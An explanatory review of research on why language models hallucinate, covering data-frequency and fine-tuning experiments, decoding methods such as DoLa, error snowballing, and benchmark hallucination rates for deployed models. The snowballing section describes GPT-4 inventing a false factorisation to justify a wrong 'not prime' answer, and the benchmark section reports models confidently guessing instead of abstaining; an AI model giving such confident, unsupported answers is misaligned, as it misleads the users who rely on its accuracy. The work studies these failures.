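Tests with physical robots are stricter because researchers can compare a prediction with what really happened. For *WorldOracle*, Duan, Chen and colleagues (2026) recorded robots and human hands picking up fruit, hanging towels, pouring water and opening drawers. They gave each world model the first image and the full sequence of movements, from which it generated a video of the result. In one example, the real gripper closes beside a piece of fruit, but the generated video shows it lifting the fruit.

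About 40% of attempts in the human-operated test recordings failed, so a model that always predicted success would do badly. Another AI model checked the generated images against statements about the real outcome, such as whether the gripper was holding a green cup. The table gives the percentage of checks each system passed on one type of robot. The full recordings last about two minutes.

| System | First 30 seconds | Full recording |
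| --- | --- | --- |
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 72.5 | 60.3 |
| IRASim | 55.6 | 42.1 |
| Ctrl-World | 51.2 | 38.3 |
| DreamDojo | 53.3 | 38.0 |
| Cosmos 3 | 53.1 | 33.4 |

Even the best system was wrong on about 40% of the checks over a full recording. It predicted the position of the robot's arms much better, scoring 97.0 out of 100 across three camera views. It had therefore learned much more about how commands move the arms than about what happens when the gripper touches something.

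All five systems got worse as they built on their own predictions. This resembles a chatbot treating an invented date as fact, although here the errors concern a scene rather than an earlier statement. Duan and colleagues warn against attributing GE-Sim 2.0's lead to any single design feature, because the systems also differ in pretraining, architecture and memory. GE-Sim 2.0's first training data also came from a similar robot. On a different robot, Cosmos 3 passed more of the outcome checks over full recordings, 62.9% against 49.4%. That result is consistent with the coverage account but doesn't prove it.

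### Are these systems trained on observations too?

A supporter of the objective account could reply that these systems are also trained largely to predict observations. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey, describes generative world models as aiming to produce future observations, and calls hallucination a problem that almost all generative models share. On the objective account, the hallucinated grasp is the visual equivalent of an invented birthday, and both result from a loss that does not measure errors in the latent state.

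The reply is largely correct. Hansen and Wang's data included descriptions of the simulators' states, but they trained the system only on images. DINO-WM predicts features computed from images. None of these studies tests a system trained directly on states, so they cannot show that such a system would hallucinate as often.

But the reply weakens the case for today's world models. They do learn what follows from an action, which is what Alaswad and colleagues say text prediction lacks. If learning this isn't enough, models have to be trained on the states themselves, which only simulators record completely.

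Training on states would probably reduce some kinds of hallucination more than others. A system given the coordinates of every wall would have no image to misread, so it could not confuse one maze with another in the way Hansen and Wang describe. It could still ignore an action or predict an impossible event in situations its training data didn't cover, because a table of coordinates has the same gaps as a video of the same games.

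Hansen and Wang's collection would allow a direct test. Researchers could train one network on the images and a similar one on the recorded states from the same games, then use the simulators to count the impossible events that each predicts. They would need separate counts for situations that are common and rare in the data. If the training objective is the main cause, the network trained on states should make far fewer of these errors, even in rare situations. If the main cause is poor coverage in the data, both networks should fail in rare situations.

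## Experiments that keep the objective and change the data or the decoding

Researchers can keep the next-token loss and change only the training text or the method for picking each token. If a model then hallucinates much more or much less, the objective alone cannot explain its errors.

### Rare facts on the web

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) took a large set of trivia questions and counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of each question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of questions correctly when there were about ten such documents, and more than 55% when there were about 10,000. People who could read the source text did best on the questions about rare facts, so those questions were not simply harder.

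To test for cause and effect, Kandpal and colleagues trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice. Before the second run, they chose 100 questions from each frequency range and deleted every document relevant to them, which removed about 30% of the training text. Accuracy fell sharply on the questions that had lost many documents but hardly changed on those that had lost few, because the first model had mostly got them wrong too.

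Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, measured a subject's popularity by the monthly views of its Wikipedia page. Models ranging in size from 6 billion parameters to GPT-3 correctly answered between 15% and 19% of the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, out of 14,000 in total. Larger models did better mainly on popular subjects. When given a relevant Wikipedia passage, a model with 2.7 billion parameters beat GPT-3 on the questions about unpopular subjects, although such passages sometimes misled large models about popular ones.

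All these models are several generations old, so we can infer little about current accuracy from their scores. The retraining experiment is still good evidence that missing documents cause errors.

### Controlling how often facts appear

On the web, a fact's frequency correlates with many other things, such as how simply people describe it. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, therefore controlled how often facts appeared in the training data to test Kalai and Vempala's lower bound on the hallucination rate, which depends on the share of facts seen exactly once.

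They began with entries from the film database IMDb, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. They copied each entry a random number of times, drawn from a Pareto distribution, in which the chance of a number greater than x is

P(X > x) = x^(−γ)

With γ = 1, one entry in ten gets more than ten copies, compared with one in a thousand with γ = 3. Miao and Kearns then drew 10,000 entries at random from the enlarged collection as training data. Most of these were repeats when γ was low, while nearly every entry appeared only once when γ was high.

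They trained bigram models, which choose each item based only on the previous one, and had each model write 10,000 entries. An entry counted as a hallucination if it was false, such as one that named the wrong director for a real film. As the share of facts that appeared only once in the training data rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose almost linearly from about 0% to about 50%. The type of model, the training method and the number of training entries stayed the same.

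The bound subtracts miscalibration, so a hallucination rate of 50% when every fact appears once is possible only if miscalibration is at least about 0.5. Miscalibration rose with the share of rare facts. But because the number of training entries was fixed, more repetition also meant fewer different facts. A bigram model easily mixes up two films that share a genre, and there are fewer such pairs when the training data covers fewer films. Some of the effect may come from the number of different facts rather than how rare each one is.

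Miao and Kearns repeated the experiment by fine-tuning four transformers on invented biographies with the usual cross-entropy loss. The share of biographies seen only once ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%. Again, models trained with a smaller share hallucinated less. They also learned faster and recalled facts more accurately.

The researchers then tried to reduce hallucination without changing the share of rare facts. For the last third of training, they repeated a random 5% of the biographies ten times each. In T5-Small, a small model that encodes its whole input before writing, this reduced the hallucination rate by about 40%. Miscalibration rose, as the theory requires. Accuracy on direct questions stayed roughly where it was before the repetition began, whereas ordinary training would have kept improving it.

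The repeated biographies became more probable, so the model produced them more often when the choice was open. This partly explains why it made fewer false claims, even though it had learned no more facts. Miao and Kearns warn that such a model may produce the repeated facts too often.

The results were also much weaker for GPT-2 models, whose architecture is closer to that of today's chatbots. Late repetition increased their hallucinations, early repetition reduced them by 8–10%, and repetition at both stages had little or no effect. Removing rare facts from the training text could also make a model less capable of discovery, since *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) reports a positive association between facts seen once and that capacity.

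### How confidence about strangers develops

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained small transformers on invented biographies and tracked their performance during training. The models first learned general statistics, such as how common each birthplace was. Their performance then stalled at the level of an ideal predictor with no information about any individual, and the stall lasted longer when there were more people to learn about. The models learned which facts belonged to whom only after this stall.

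The model began to hallucinate at the same time as it acquired this knowledge. For biographies of people absent from its training data, it made confident wrong predictions, though with less confidence than for people in the data. Cross-entropy doesn't reward this behaviour, because an ideal predictor would have fallen back on the general statistics. This may have happened because the training text by this stage contained only people the model had already seen, so the loss never penalised overconfidence about new ones. Web text constantly introduces new names, so the effect could be weaker in models trained on it.

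Models trained first on a small group of people and then on everyone ended up with more knowledge than models trained on everyone from the start. Zucchet and colleagues found that starting with the small group shortened the stall, during which the network develops the attention patterns it needs to look up facts by name.

### True facts that make a model less accurate

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) found in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* that training a model on true facts can make it hallucinate more, though we would expect it to help if gaps in the data cause hallucination. They sorted questions by how reliably PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, could answer them, then fine-tuned copies of the model on different sets of questions with correct answers. The table shows the copies' accuracy on other questions that the original model had consistently answered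 correctly.

| Facts used for fine-tuning | Training stopped early | Training continued until all were learned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Facts the model reliably recalled | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| A natural mixture | 98.0% | 95.5% |
| Facts unknown to the model | 95.6% | 55.8% |

In the last column, replacing familiar facts with unfamiliar ones raised the error rate from 1.6% to 44.2%, even though every training answer was true. The model learned the unfamiliar facts slowly, and its accuracy fell in proportion to the number it had learned. Stopping training before it had learned many of them prevented most of this loss of accuracy.

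This is strong evidence that data can change the hallucination rate under a fixed loss, but it doesn't fit the simplest form of the coverage account, because the model got questions wrong that it could previously answer correctly. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning mostly teaches a model how to use its knowledge, and that training on unfamiliar answers teaches it to state things it has no basis for.

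*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (Dang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) investigated which unfamiliar facts do the most harm, using invented people with a birth year, a death year, a university and a subject of study. When all the examples of one kind of fact were new to the model, its accuracy on known facts of that kind fell by more than half. Keeping some familiar examples of the same kind considerably reduced this loss, even when most of the examples were new.

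Dang and colleagues found that models that hallucinated more also attended less to the person's name in the question. Adding a few familiar facts near the end of training restored this attention and repaired much of the damage. Zucchet and colleagues found that attention hardly changed when they trained a model on new people, although the model quickly forgot the old ones. They place the damage in the feed-forward layers, where the network stores associations. Both explanations could be right for their own setting, because Dang and colleagues used a much larger model and trained it on questions and answers.

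### Tracing answers to an open corpus

The developers of OLMo 2 published its entire training corpus, so other researchers can check what the model has seen. *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares multiple-choice questions written from documents in the corpus with questions about events after the model's release.

The 32-billion-parameter version correctly answered 83% of questions from academic documents and 80% of those from web pages, but only 44% of those about later events. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 76%, 70% and about 33%. These gaps are probably too large because of how Ye and colleagues selected the questions about later events. To exclude anything the models might already know, they kept only those that all three sizes of OLMo had answered wrongly in every one of 11 attempts without answer options.

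Even so, the largest model was wrong on 17–20% of the questions about documents in its own training corpus. For names that appeared exactly once in the corpus, linear probes on the activations scored 84%, while the models answered only 54% of the questions correctly. Training had evidently left some trace of these facts that the models didn't use when answering. The gap between the probes and the answers was smaller in larger models.

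The largest model was also better at judging its own answers about documents it had seen (80–84% correct) than about later events (53–55%). The reverse was true of the smallest model, which scored 28–34% on the documents and 61–66% on later events, perhaps because it tended to call its answers wrong and its answers about later events usually were.

### Errors on well-covered facts

Models get some facts wrong even when those facts are common in the training text. BLOOM wrongly answered as many as 45% of the questions that had about 10,000 relevant documents each. Only a third of the relevant documents in a sample that Kandpal and colleagues checked by hand contained enough information to answer the question, but at that rate each of these questions would still have thousands of documents that did.

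A common fact can also keep a model from learning a rarer one. *PretrainRL* (2026) gives the example of a corpus that says "Brand A shoes are red" 1,000 times as often as "Brand B shoes are blue". A model might learn to associate shoes with red whatever the brand. If it always gave red a probability of 1,000/1,001, its average loss on the colour would be only about 0.008, so learning the difference between the brands would reduce its loss very little. Mallen and colleagues found something similar in real models, which often answered "red" to questions about colour.

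*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) calls such habits high-frequency shortcuts and argues that they can lead a model away from the correct inference. Both the objective and the data contribute, since either more balanced data or a loss that gave rare distinctions more weight would help.

### Temperature, nucleus sampling and greedy decoding

Decoding experiments leave even the weights unchanged. Suppose a model has to name the capital of Australia and gives four cities the probabilities in the second column of this table. The columns to the right show how different decoding settings change those probabilities.

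| City | Model's probability | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 2 | Nucleus sampling (0.9) | Greedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Canberra | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 1 |
| Sydney | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0 |
| Melbourne | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0 |
| Perth | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0 | 0 |

Sampling at temperature T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and then rescales the results to add up to one. Nucleus sampling keeps the most probable tokens until their total reaches a threshold, here 0.9, and drops the rest. Canberra and Sydney together reach only 0.85, so nucleus sampling also keeps Melbourne, which brings the total to the threshold, and drops Perth.

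The correct answer is Canberra, so plain sampling gives a false answer 40% of the time, nucleus sampling 37%, and a temperature of 0.5 only 17%, while greedy decoding is always right. If the model had learned from careless writers and the probabilities of Canberra and Sydney were swapped, plain sampling would give a false answer 75% of the time and a temperature of 0.5 would give one 86% of the time, while greedy decoding would always answer Sydney.

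Both situations occur in practice. When Gekhman and colleagues sorted the questions for PaLM 2-S, they tried each with ten different prompts, once with greedy decoding and 16 times with sampling at a temperature of 0.5. The results were as follows:

- For 24% of the questions, greedy decoding was always right.
- For 23%, it was right with some prompts and wrong with others.
- For 17%, it was never right, but sampling sometimes was.
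- For 36%, neither method ever gave the right answer.

One question in the 17% group was about the occupation of Scott McGrew, a journalist. Greedy answers included "film director" and "actor", while sampling sometimes produced "journalist". The correct answer had some probability, but choosing the most probable text did not produce it. For questions in the last group, none of the decoding settings tested would have been enough to produce the correct answer.

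### Errors that survive resampling

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, examined the errors that decoding changes are least likely to fix. They gave 22,267 factual questions to five base models and their chat-tuned versions and picked out the wrong answers whose tokens had an average probability of at least 0.95. They then sampled ten new answers to each of 1,000 such questions from two of the chat models. At a temperature of 0.7, the same false answer persisted in 68% of cases for one model and 72% for the other, and the correct answer appeared only 6–7% of the time.

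These percentages are rough. An answer of four or five tokens whose tokens have an average probability of 0.95 should come back about 80% of the time under plain sampling at a temperature of 1, but Huang and colleagues report 44–50%. Their tables are also inconsistent about whether chat tuning raised or lowered accuracy, but both sets of results show many more confident errors after tuning.

In one family of models, they counted these errors after each stage of training. The base model made 63. Instruction tuning, which keeps the cross-entropy loss but changes the data, raised the number to 258. Preference training raised it to 621, and reinforcement learning with checked answers raised it to 852. Confident correct answers also became more common, so the share of confident answers that were false rose less steeply, from about 4% in the base model to 8% after instruction tuning and 13% at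 the end. Much of the increase in confident errors therefore came from the later stages, which do change the objective. Changing the temperature afterwards did little to reverse the increase.

### Comparing the layers

DoLa, a method by Chuang and colleagues, tries to make better use of what a model already represents. It relies on evidence that the later layers of a transformer carry more of the meaning, while the earlier ones handle simpler patterns such as parts of speech. The software reads off a next-token prediction from an earlier layer, l, as well as from the last one, L. According to *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (2026), it then scores each plausible token by

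F(x) = log (q_L(x) / q_l(x))

where q_L and q_l are the probabilities from the two layers. It excludes implausible tokens, because a tiny probability can also grow by a large factor.

Suppose Sydney has a probability of 0.40 in the earlier layer and 0.45 in the last, while Canberra goes from 0.05 to 0.40. Ordinary greedy decoding picks Sydney. But Sydney's probability grows by a factor of 1.125 and Canberra's by a factor of 8, so DoLa gives Canberra a probability of about 0.88. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, describes several variants, including one that extrapolates the trend beyond the last layer.

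Huang and colleagues found that changing the decoding removed few confident errors. On 4,422 questions, a version of DoLa reduced confident errors from 324 to 297, or by 8.3%, and kept 97.1% of the correct answers. If the model had given more than about 930 confident correct answers, the method would have spoiled more correct answers than it fixed wrong ones. Asking for ten answers and taking the majority removed 6.8% of the confident errors.

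The original method chooses the earlier layer separately for each token, but their simpler version always used a layer two or four steps from the end. They found that wrong answers become more probable than correct ones at about that point, so a comparison with a much earlier layer might do better. But when the model is confidently wrong, the correct token usually ranks low, often below 50th, and a method that considers only plausible tokens cannot retrieve it. We can conclude little from the experiment about less confident errors, which were much more common.

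### Does every token add risk?

One popular argument holds that long answers are bound to go wrong because a model writes them token by token. If each token has a probability e of being a mistake, then an answer of n tokens is entirely correct with probability

P(no mistakes) = (1 − e)ⁿ

With e = 0.01 and n = 100, this is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. At 1,000 tokens, it is about 0.00004.

The formula assumes that every token carries the same risk, that the risks are independent, and that one mistake makes the whole answer wrong. In ordinary text, most tokens are either almost determined by the previous ones or have several acceptable alternatives. In a 100-token answer, perhaps only five tokens state a fact, such as a name or a date. If only those five carry a 1% risk, the chance of a fully correct answer is 0.99⁵, or about 95%. A model may also correct a mistake later in the text. *From Architecture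 to Output* (2026) cites earlier work in which models partly recovered from errors that researchers had inserted.

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, tested whether false claims in long answers occur independently of one another. The study used web searches to check whether each claim was supported. Claims that followed an unsupported claim were more likely to be unsupported than claims that followed a supported one, by a factor of 1.08 in the smallest Qwen3 model and 1.71 in a model with 8 billion parameters. The comparison included only answers with both kinds of claim, which partly controls for difficult topics. Neighbouring claims may still concern the same obscure detail, so part of this association could reflect gaps in the model's knowledge.

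Chakrabarti's conclusion that larger models are less reliable is true only in a relative sense. After a supported claim, the chance that the next one is unsupported fell from 0.74 in the smallest model to 0.29 in the larger one. Multiplying these by the two ratios gives the chance after an unsupported claim, roughly 0.80 and 0.50, so the larger model was more reliable in both cases. Similarly, from the start of an answer to the end, the rate of unsupported claims rose by 153% in the largest Qwen3 model, from 11% to about 28%, and by 14% in the smallest, from 63% to about 72%.

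Dependence between errors doesn't strengthen the original argument. The chance that an answer contains no mistakes depends only on the risk of making a first one. If one mistake leads to others, answers that already contain a mistake get worse, but the number of such answers doesn't increase.

### Snowballing

The best-known evidence that an early mistake can cause later ones comes from Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. They asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 three kinds of yes-or-no question, 500 of each:

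- whether a number is prime (it always was)
- whether a US senator had represented a given state and attended a given university (none had)
- whether a series of listed flights connects two cities (it never did)

Both models began with "yes" or "no" more than 95% of the time and then explained their answer. GPT-4 was right on only 17% of the questions and ChatGPT on 40%. In one case, GPT-4 answered that 9677 was not prime because it equals 13 × 745, but 13 × 745 is 9685. When Zhang and colleagues asked in a new conversation whether 13 is a factor of 9677, GPT-4 correctly answered no. In these separate checks, GPT-4 identified 87% of its own false justifications as false, and ChatGPT identified 67%.

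Missing knowledge cannot easily explain these justifications. Theoretical work suggests that a transformer cannot, in general, solve such problems in the single step before its first word, so its "yes" or "no" is close to a guess. That word stays in the context, and the most probable continuation is an explanation that agrees with it, much as in the theory of self-delusion. The recognition rates may be somewhat too high, because any "no" from the model counted as recognizing a false justification, so a general tendency to say "no" would have raised them.

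Temperatures of 0.6 and 0.9 hardly changed the error rates. Asking the models to think step by step before answering helped far more. It removed all the errors on the senator questions and reduced the error rates to at most 10% on the prime questions and 30% on the flight questions. But when the models made a wrong step in their reasoning, they usually continued from it.

Chakrabarti tried to interrupt this process during decoding. At each risky point, a stronger model supplied probabilities, and the software lowered the probability of tokens on which the two models disagreed by an unusual amount. This reduced unsupported claims in the rest of the answer by 35–74% across six models. The adjustment kept the average disagreement between the models constant, but it still relied on the stronger model's knowledge. The result is evidence that early choices affect later claims, but only weak evidence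 that a better decoding rule could achieve as much without a stronger model.

### Correcting mistakes

Simply asking a model to review its answers can make them worse. When Huang and colleagues tried this with an 8-billion-parameter chat model, the review removed 4.9% of the confident errors but also almost 19% of the correct answers. A later version of the model kept only 1.9% of its correct answers.

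Models trained to reason at length do much better on some tasks. When GPT-5.5 could reason before answering, it got only 0.3% of *HalluWorld*'s chess questions wrong. If that reasoning ran to 1,000 tokens and any mistake in it made the answer wrong, the risk of a mistake would be at most about three in a million per token. Such a model either makes very few serious mistakes or corrects most of them. We can't tell which from the scores, but both possibilities contradict the assumption of a 1% risk at every token.

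The same benchmark's grid worlds showed that longer reasoning doesn't always help. Mistakes may accumulate when a model cannot reliably check its intermediate steps. In chess, it can check each move against known rules, but the rules of an invented world may be uncertain.

### Comparing the effects

The studies measure different things, so their percentages can't be ranked against each other. PaLM 2-S allows the closest comparison, because Gekhman and colleagues varied both its fine-tuning data and its decoding. After full training, the choice of fine-tuning facts changed accuracy by 43 percentage points on questions that the model had originally always answered correctly. For 17% of all questions, greedy decoding never produced the right answer but sampling sometimes did.

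The largest changes elsewhere also came from changing the data. The bigram models' hallucination rate varied by about 50 percentage points, while DoLa removed 8.3% of the confident errors in a chat model. But Miao and Kearns's early repetition, also a change to the data, reduced hallucination in GPT-2 models by only 8–10%, about the same relative reduction as DoLa's.

These results show that the objective isn't the only cause, but they don't measure how much it contributes. Nearly all the data experiments used cross-entropy, and a different loss might have made the models less sensitive to rare facts. TruthRL's reward for abstaining, for example, greatly reduced false answers without teaching the model more facts. A full comparison would vary both the loss and the frequency of facts in the same experiment, and count abstentions separately from false answers.

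## Hallucination rates in deployed systems

People outside OpenAI and Google cannot retrain GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4 with a different loss function, but they can ask such models thousands of questions and count the false answers separately from the abstentions. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis does this with its AA-Omniscience test.

### How AA-Omniscience counts guesses

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 6,000 questions across 42 topics, from law and health to software engineering. An AI agent wrote the questions from authoritative publications, removed ambiguous ones and tried the rest on models from several companies to make sure they were hard. The models being tested have no documents or tools, and are told to answer only if they are confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong.

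One question asks for the heating value of a type of coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The correct answer is 24.8. The grader, another language model, marks "25" as partially correct and "28.0" as incorrect. If the model replies that it isn't certain, the grader marks the question as not attempted. With c correct, p partially correct and i incorrect answers, and a abstentions, the three measures are

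accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

net score = 100 · (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The hallucination rate is the share of false answers among the responses that weren't correct, which also include partial answers and abstentions. A rate of 50% therefore doesn't mean that half of a model's answers are false.

Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) compares two models that show how a more accurate model can have the higher rate. GPT-6 Astra had an accuracy of 63% and a hallucination rate of 51%, while Gemini 4 Argon had 50% and 15%. For every 100 questions, that works out as follows:

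| | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 63 | 50 |
| Not correct | 37 | 50 |
| False | 19 (51% of 37) | 7.5 (15% of 50) |
| Partially correct or abstained | 18 | 42.5 |

The two systems' published net scores, 43 and 42, are almost equal because a false answer loses as many points as a correct one earns. For a user who would deduct twice as many points for a false answer, Argon would be clearly better, scoring 35 (50 − 15) against 25 (63 − 38).

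A model with a higher hallucination rate can also give fewer false answers. In late 2025, Grok 4 answered 39% of questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 64%, which works out to about 39 false answers per 100 questions. Claude Fable 5.1 later had a rate of 72.6%, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), but it answered 67.2% of the questions correctly, so it gave about 24 false answers per 100.

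A model can reach a very low rate by declining to answer almost every question. For a time, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' list, at 1%. Jackson and colleagues note that a model that always abstained would have had a net score of 0 and ranked fourth among the 36 models they first tested.

### The figures for autumn 2026

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) updated the test to version 1.1, removing questions that had become too easy, adding new ones and correcting flawed ones. The table combines figures from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Values marked "about" are calculated from the published figures.

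| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | False answers per 100 questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 69% | about 22 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | – | 59% | – |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | – | 55% | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | 50% | about 17 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | about 5 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | about 2 |

Artificial Analysis ranks GPT-6.2 Astra second in accuracy, behind Claude Fable 5.2. If Astra is at least as accurate as Opus 5.5, it gives at most about 21 false answers per 100 questions. Astra and Argon therefore differ about fifteenfold in hallucination rate and possibly tenfold in the number of false answers.

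All these models were first trained to predict the next token, so that training cannot by itself explain why one guesses much more often than another. It could still explain why they all have gaps in their knowledge. Argon answered 48% of questions correctly, compared with about 65% for Opus 5.5, so its low hallucination rate comes from declining to answer rather than from knowing more, and is not evidence that it has a better model of the world.

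### What else differs between the models

The companies don't disclose their training data or how they did the later training, so outsiders cannot tell which difference between the models matters most. Size probably affects accuracy, since Artificial Analysis (2026) found a strong relationship between the two among models with published weights. The models also ran at different effort settings, "high" for the Gemini models and "max" for the others in the table. GPT-6 Astra's net score was 44 at "high" and 43 at "max", but a model's net score can stay the same even when it guesses more or less often.

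Some results combine answers from more than one model. When a question triggers a safety filter, Anthropic's Fable models can pass it to another Claude model, which happened in about 8% of tasks when Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5 on its full set of benchmarks. A model may also guess less simply because it is better at following the instruction to abstain. Most people who use a chatbot never give it that instruction.

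Measured hallucination rates also depend on the choice of questions. When Artificial Analysis changed its question set, GPT-6 Astra's rate went from 51% to 50%, but Argon's fell from 15% to 4%. The ratio between the two rates grew from about 3 to 12 within a month. Flawed questions may be part of the reason. If the answer key is wrong, the grader counts a correct answer as a hallucination, and when a model seldom guesses, these grading errors make up a larger share of its recorded hallucinations.

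Comparisons between closely related models avoid some of these problems. According to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, the hallucination rate fell from 88% for Gemini 3 Pro to 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, while accuracy rose only from 54% to 55%. False answers therefore fell from about 40 to about 22 per 100 questions. A change in when the model answers or abstains explains this much better than a change in its knowledge. Google would not have needed a new pretraining objective to make that change, as the experiments with rewards for abstaining showed in small models.

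*KGHaluBench* (2026) tests models on questions about people, places and other entities. Two models of similar size, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, each gave a description that matched the entity in 38.8% of cases. But Llama hallucinated in 30.0% of cases and Gemma in 58.7%, because Llama abstained on about 31% of the questions and Gemma on less than 3%. Abstaining often can also make a model less useful. GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer about half of the questions on the same benchmark.

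### OpenAI's own figures

The best-known rise in hallucination came in April 2025, when OpenAI released the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini. On PersonQA, OpenAI's test of facts about people, o3 had a hallucination rate of about 33% and o4-mini a higher one, as The Day After AI's *ChatGPT 5.1 vs Rivals* recounts. OpenAI's system card, the safety report published with the models, gives these figures:

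| Model | Correct | Hallucination rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| o1 | 47% | 16% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% |

OpenAI's o3 was also right more often than its predecessor, o1, although many people took the results as a sign that reasoning models were getting worse. If both columns are shares of all questions, o1 gave neither a correct nor a false answer to 37% of them, compared with only 8% for o3. OpenAI attributed this to o3 making more claims overall, both true and false. The smaller o4-mini had less knowledge than o1 but still answered most of the questions.

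The rise did not continue in later models. On the original version of AA-Omniscience, the hallucination rate fell from 81% for GPT-5 to 51% for GPT-5.1, and was still 51% for GPT-6 Astra. Accuracy rose from 39% for GPT-5 to 63% for GPT-6 Astra, so false answers fell from about 49 to 19 per 100 questions. On version 1.1, however, the hallucination rate rose from 50% for GPT-6 Astra to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

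The hallucination rates that companies report for their own models can depend a lot on the details of the evaluation. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra. Early copies gave the model a hallucination rate of 4.2%, but by 5:20 that afternoon the figure was 2%. The rate for the older GPT-5.6 Sol had also fallen, from 12.2% to 9.4%. Nobody retrained a model in those few hours. OpenAI said that it had made fixes so that the numbers would reflect its best estimate of the available models' performance.

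Artificial Analysis measured a hallucination rate of 51% for the same GPT-6 Astra. Part of the gap arises because Artificial Analysis divides by the number of questions the model didn't answer correctly. As a share of all questions, the rate is 19%. The rest of the gap must come from differences in the questions, the grading or the tools the model could use. A company's figures are mainly useful for comparing its own models on the same test. Google says that Gemini 4 Neon, released in November 2026, had its lowest hallucination rate yet in internal tests, but 凤凰网's *谷歌发布Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), a Chinese news report on the release, gives no figure to compare with those of earlier models.

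### Answering with a search engine

AA-Omniscience tests what models can recall, but many products can look things up. Gemini 4 Neon, for example, can check facts with Google Search and Google Maps. If a model makes far fewer false claims with a search engine than without one, many of its false claims come from limited access to information when it answers.

Web search eliminated most of the errors two models made on SimpleQA, OpenAI's benchmark of short factual questions. Without search, GPT-4o answered 38% of the questions correctly and gave false answers to 61%, while the smaller GPT-4o mini answered only 9% correctly. In March 2025, OpenAI reported that versions of the two models with web search scored 90% and 88%, which removed almost all of the difference between them.

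The comparison is imperfectly controlled because OpenAI had trained the search versions to use the web. The benchmark also favours search, since it uses questions whose answers could be found online. Even so, both versions of each model came from next-token pretraining, and at most about a tenth of the answers were false when the model could search the web.

Retrieved documents can also make a model guess more often. Before Wei and colleagues trained it with TruthRL, the Llama model abstained less often with retrieved documents than without them. It gave more correct answers, but also slightly more false ones. By Artificial Analysis' formula, its hallucination rate would have risen from 78% to 87%. Having a document may have made the model more likely to answer, whether or not the document contained the answer.

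The benefit of search also depends on the model's existing knowledge. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model has to interpret the acronyms in a question correctly to search for the right thing. It also has to detect when a search is needed. A poorly calibrated model may give a wrong date with high confidence instead of looking it up, even when a single query would find the right page. Jackson and colleagues therefore suggest that a model with little knowledge but a low hallucination rate may work well with tools. Their example is Claude 4.5 Haiku, which had an accuracy of only 16% but a hallucination rate of 26%.

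### Errors with the right source in view

A model writing a summary has the whole source in its input, so it doesn't lack access to the information it needs. The software company Vectara keeps a public ranking of models by how often their summaries contain information that is not in the source, as judged by a separate model. The lowest rate that The Day After AI lists is about 0.6%, or roughly one summary in 170, for a model from the Chinese company Ant Group.

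A low hallucination score is weak evidence of how reliable a model will be in harder work with documents. In *HalluWorld*, GPT-5.5 had the complete terminal log and still sometimes gave definite answers that the log didn't support. Artificial Analysis now runs a test of legal work in which judges check every document a model writes against its sources. Work that contains a serious hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets all the other criteria.

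When a model misreports a sentence that is in its context, neither the rarity of the fact nor the lack of a search engine can explain the error. One possible cause is the training objective, since a detail common in similar documents is probable text even when this document lacks it. But sampling could also pick an unlikely word, and a model trained on summaries with unsupported details would learn to add them. Ranking finished models by their hallucination rates cannot show which of these causes is responsible.
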